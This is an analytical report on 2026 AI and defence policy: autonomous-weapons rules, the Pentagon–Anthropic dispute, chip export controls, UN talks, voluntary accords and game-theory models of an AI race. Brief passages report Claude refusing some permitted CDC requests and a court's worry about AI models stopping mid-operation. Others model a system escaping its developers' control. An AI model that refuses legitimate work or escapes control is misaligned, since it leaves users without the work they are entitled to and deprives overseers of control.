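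Lawmakers also attach smaller penalties. The defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the July versions of the House and Senate bills for 2027. Both tried to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate's version relied more on compulsory reports and on travel limits for officials who had not met set objectives, while the House's was friendlier to industry. Such clauses mainly get Congress information, because an official who delivers the report can travel again regardless of what it reveals about a weapon.

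### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban weapons that choose their own targets or require a person to approve each attack. For some weapons, the appropriate level may be a decision about where and when to switch them on.

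The directive's strongest requirement is a senior review, which happens twice:

1. Before formal development starts, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials check that the design allows for human judgement, that there is a plan for testing it and that lawyers have examined it.
2. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials check that it has performed as intended in realistic conditions, that operators understand it and that it resists tampering.

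Weapons exempt from the review include semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle one by one. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Because of the exemptions, the definition a weapon falls under can determine whether it needs a senior review. A drone that proposes a target and waits for its pilot to confirm is semi-autonomous, but the same drone needs a senior review if an update removes the confirmation step. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

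Because the directive is a policy and not a law, a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The board that Hegseth set up in January 2026 can waive requirements not set by law, which appears to include those in the directive. Congress has responded with two reporting requirements, neither of which prevents a waiver. The 2025 defence law requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

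Reviewers are under pressure to approve weapons faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to shorten the process for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. Speed is easier to defend for these weapons than for others, since most of their targets have nobody aboard. Hegseth also proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and its planners received near-term deadlines two months later, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command will probably give reviewers more weapons to examine.

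### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also set conditions. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the dispute.

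In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

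The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he would not give a supplier a veto and said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

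Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, notes that these orders are in tension with another part of Hegseth's announcement, which had Anthropic continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

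Hegseth applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached different results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the label during the case |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Strikes down one label, the contractor ban and the government-wide ban |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upholds the other label by two votes to one |

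In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment. The government first argued that Anthropic could access its software after delivery, but later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with the company straight after calling it a danger. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but objected to the wider penalties.

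The majority in Washington thought it reasonable to label a company that had refused to allow these uses. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the judges took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. A model can refuse a task because of its training even if its maker has no access to it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. So the Pentagon's worry has some basis, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one made for national security users.

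Both sides also worry about the precedent. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that armed forces cannot base plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic says the Washington ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

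The ban has therefore been only partly reversed. The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from the procurements that the surviving label covers. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that a senior official reaffirmed that policy in September despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

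Even if Anthropic wins, its conditions bind only buyers of Claude. The Pentagon can buy from a company with fewer objections, so a supplier's limit restrains the Pentagon only if every other supplier either insists on the same limit or has much worse models. If "any lawful use" becomes the standard clause, the remaining limits on autonomous weapons will be the law of armed conflict and Directive 3000.09, which allows such weapons after a review.

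### Chip export controls

A state can subsidise computing power for its own laboratories or use export controls to make it scarcer and more expensive for a rival's. In the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, with β at 0.5, halving a rival's computing power lowers its performance by 29 per cent. If the two competitors were evenly matched before, their chances of winning become 59 and 41 per cent. Doubling the favoured competitor's computing power would have the same effect on the odds, but taxpayers would pay for it, whereas chipmakers pay for an export control through lost sales.

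Restricting a rival's chips also has the opposite effect on safety from a subsidy. Less computing power makes the rival's work safer if θ, the trade-off between safety and performance, is high, and more dangerous if θ is low. A government that restricts chips to make AI safer therefore assumes that θ is high. Controls may also increase enmity, which makes a race more dangerous in the Oxford model.

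American policy on chip exports to China has changed several times since the first broad controls of October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. That summer it allowed the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. Supporters argue that Chinese firms will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy it. Opponents answer that the chips will help China's armed forces and laboratories long before any such dependence is useful to the United States.

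The earlier rules also left a gap. They restricted shipping chips to China but not renting them elsewhere, so Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

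There is good evidence that chip export controls hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In June 2025 an American export official told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources saying that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access to chips entirely. Moonshot has an interest in the policy, but its forecast suggests that rented chips mattered a great deal.

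DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against export controls than it first appears, because the company trained its best-known models on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Smuggling is a clearer failure of the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington institute, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

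Export controls can also lead a rival to increase its own funding. China's third chip fund followed the 2022 controls and was much larger than the second, though other motives may explain part of the increase. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged firms from buying the H20 even when the United States allowed its sale, which gave domestic chipmakers a more secure market. Controls therefore probably slow Chinese laboratories now but make it more likely that China will eventually have a chip industry that American controls cannot restrict. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts and what the United States does with the time.

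### UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Their draft text would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of armed conflict, and would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons and where and for how long they can be used. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

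The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient, and the United States has preferred voluntary commitments. The UN General Assembly does not require consensus, and large majorities there have voted for more work on the subject. But its resolutions on weapons are not binding, and support among the states with the most advanced programmes has weakened. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar text a year earlier, and Russia both voted against it.

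The group's mandate led up to the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The conference could extend the talks or order negotiations, but it could not create binding limits immediately. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states accept it, and it binds only the states that accept it. No protocol in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

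In 1995 the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But other weapons could supply most of the lasers' military value, and an inspector could recognise such a laser. Autonomous drones are militarily useful, and their autonomy comes from software, which is harder for an inspector to recognise.

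States that want a ban could negotiate without the objectors, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty has more than 160 members but never included the United States, Russia or China. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine. A treaty without the main military powers can still stigmatize a weapon, but members that border a non-member may abandon it when they feel threatened.

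### The agreements of 2026

Governments and companies have found it easier to agree on voluntary principles. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, and the United States and China did not.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Gan describes its four layers of safety measures: internal controls that monitor what each company's models can do, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, and the companies do not have to publish their audit results. A later law could make the four layers compulsory.

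The accord also does not cover the speed of AI development. Gan's model therefore implies that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from getting ahead. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work, though the model does not measure how well audits work. Regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement to slow down would probably raise more.

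The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. These alerts could prevent two laboratories from making the same mistake, but a warning also shows rivals how far the sender's work has progressed.

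On 23 November Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). They have not yet agreed to anything.

| Agreement | Who accepted it | Legal force | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | 35 countries | None | The United States and China |
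| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six American companies | None | Penalties, limits on speed, foreign companies |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Voluntary pledges | Deadlines, common risk limits, the United States, China, Google and Meta |

Neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call includes both the American and Chinese governments as signatories, so neither can resolve the security dilemma between them. The two governments came closest to such an agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addresses the most dangerous use of AI but covers almost none of the government spending on AI.

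### Selfish reasons to stop

Two works argue that rival states could stop racing without trusting each other's good intentions, because racing is bad for the state that does it. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from the usual case for racing to superintelligence, which is that the first state to have it could defeat any other, even a nuclear power. The stronger this case is, the worse three dangers of racing become. Rivals would have strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A state that lost control of the system would face something able to defeat its own armed forces. Whoever kept control of it would have enough power at home to end democratic checks.

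This argument works only against people who accept its premise. If AI gives its owner a large but temporary advantage, most of the trap and much of the urgency disappear. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this. They treat keeping a general technological lead as a different policy from racing to superintelligence, and they do not argue against it. Their case therefore applies to very little of what governments now fund.

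In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a disaster would have to be before a self-interested state would pause. In their model, two states each choose either to race or to pause and make development as safe as possible. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk that the winner's system escapes control. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses *C* in a disaster. The result also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner takes, and how uncertain the technology is.

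In a simplified version, the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone wins 90 per cent of the time. If its rival pauses, a state can expect 0.5 from pausing and 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) from racing, so pausing is better when *C* is above about 2. If its rival races, the state can expect 0.1 − 0.135*C* from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* from racing, so pausing is better only when *C* is above about 22.

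| Cost of a disaster (*C*) | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Confidence in the rival's pause needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race | No confidence is enough |
| 2.5 | Pause | Race | 80% |
| 5 | Pause | Race | 38% |
| 10 | Pause | Race | 14% |
| 25 | Pause | Pause | None |

Roussel and colleagues call the situation in the top row Preemption and the one in the bottom row Safe Harmony. The rows between are a stag hunt, which they call Trust. A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise when one state is well ahead. In it, the leader pauses and the other state races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

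Reducing the advantage of winning also makes states more willing to pause. If the loser received 0.3 instead of nothing, a state would prefer a joint pause once *C* was above 1.1 instead of 2. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did this by promising civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. None of the AI agreements of 2026 offers a comparable share of the benefits.

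The result depends heavily on putting the risk at 15 per cent. If a government puts it at 1 per cent, it will race against a pausing rival unless a disaster is more than 43 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of a disaster is growing, and cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the result holds only if governments, including China's, fear a disaster, and in his January strategy Hegseth ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. Two of the seven researchers also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

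### Verification and cheating

In the middle rows of the table, each state needs evidence that the other has paused. Large training runs are fairly easy to find today. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips about a month if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. The chips and their cooling would draw around 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A site that large is visible to satellites. Very few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could also count the chips as they leave.

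This may not last. If better methods halved the computing power needed every year, the same run would need only about 6,000 chips after four years, which would fit in an ordinary data centre. Chips already sold are another problem, because the middle estimate of how many were smuggled into China in 2024 alone exceeds the number needed for the run above.

Inspectors who find a data centre must also work out what it is being used for. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which verification has worked before. That description fits a secret government laboratory better than a company that trains a more capable model each year in the same data centres that serve its customers. Inspectors could examine records of what the chips ran, but the same access would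 help them steal the model, so even a state that is complying may refuse inspections.

Verification is harder still for autonomous weapons. Cold War inspectors could count missiles, but a drone that needs its pilot's approval to fire can look identical to one that does not, and an army could change one into the other with a software update after the inspectors leave. States could more easily check behaviour, for example whether armed drones stay out of an agreed zone.

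Critics of a moratorium reply that restraint rewards states that cheat. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after a public appeal to prohibit it. There is some precedent for the critics' concern. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

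For superintelligence, the reply depends on the belief that a cheater would benefit. In every row of the table except the top one, a state that races against a pausing rival does worse than if both had paused, even if nobody catches it, because it would suffer the disaster too. In those cases, verification serves to reassure and does not have to be perfect. A government that thinks the danger is small is in the top row, where an agreement will hold only if the other side can detect cheating and respond before the cheater wins.

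For most weapons, the critics have a stronger argument. A state that secretly lets its drones choose their own targets may gain an advantage in battle while other people bear most of the harm. Limits on such weapons are unreliable if they depend on a rival's promise, so the limits most likely to last are those a state would want to keep even if its rival cheated. One example is realistic testing before a weapon enters service, because a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle is also less useful to the state that deploys it.
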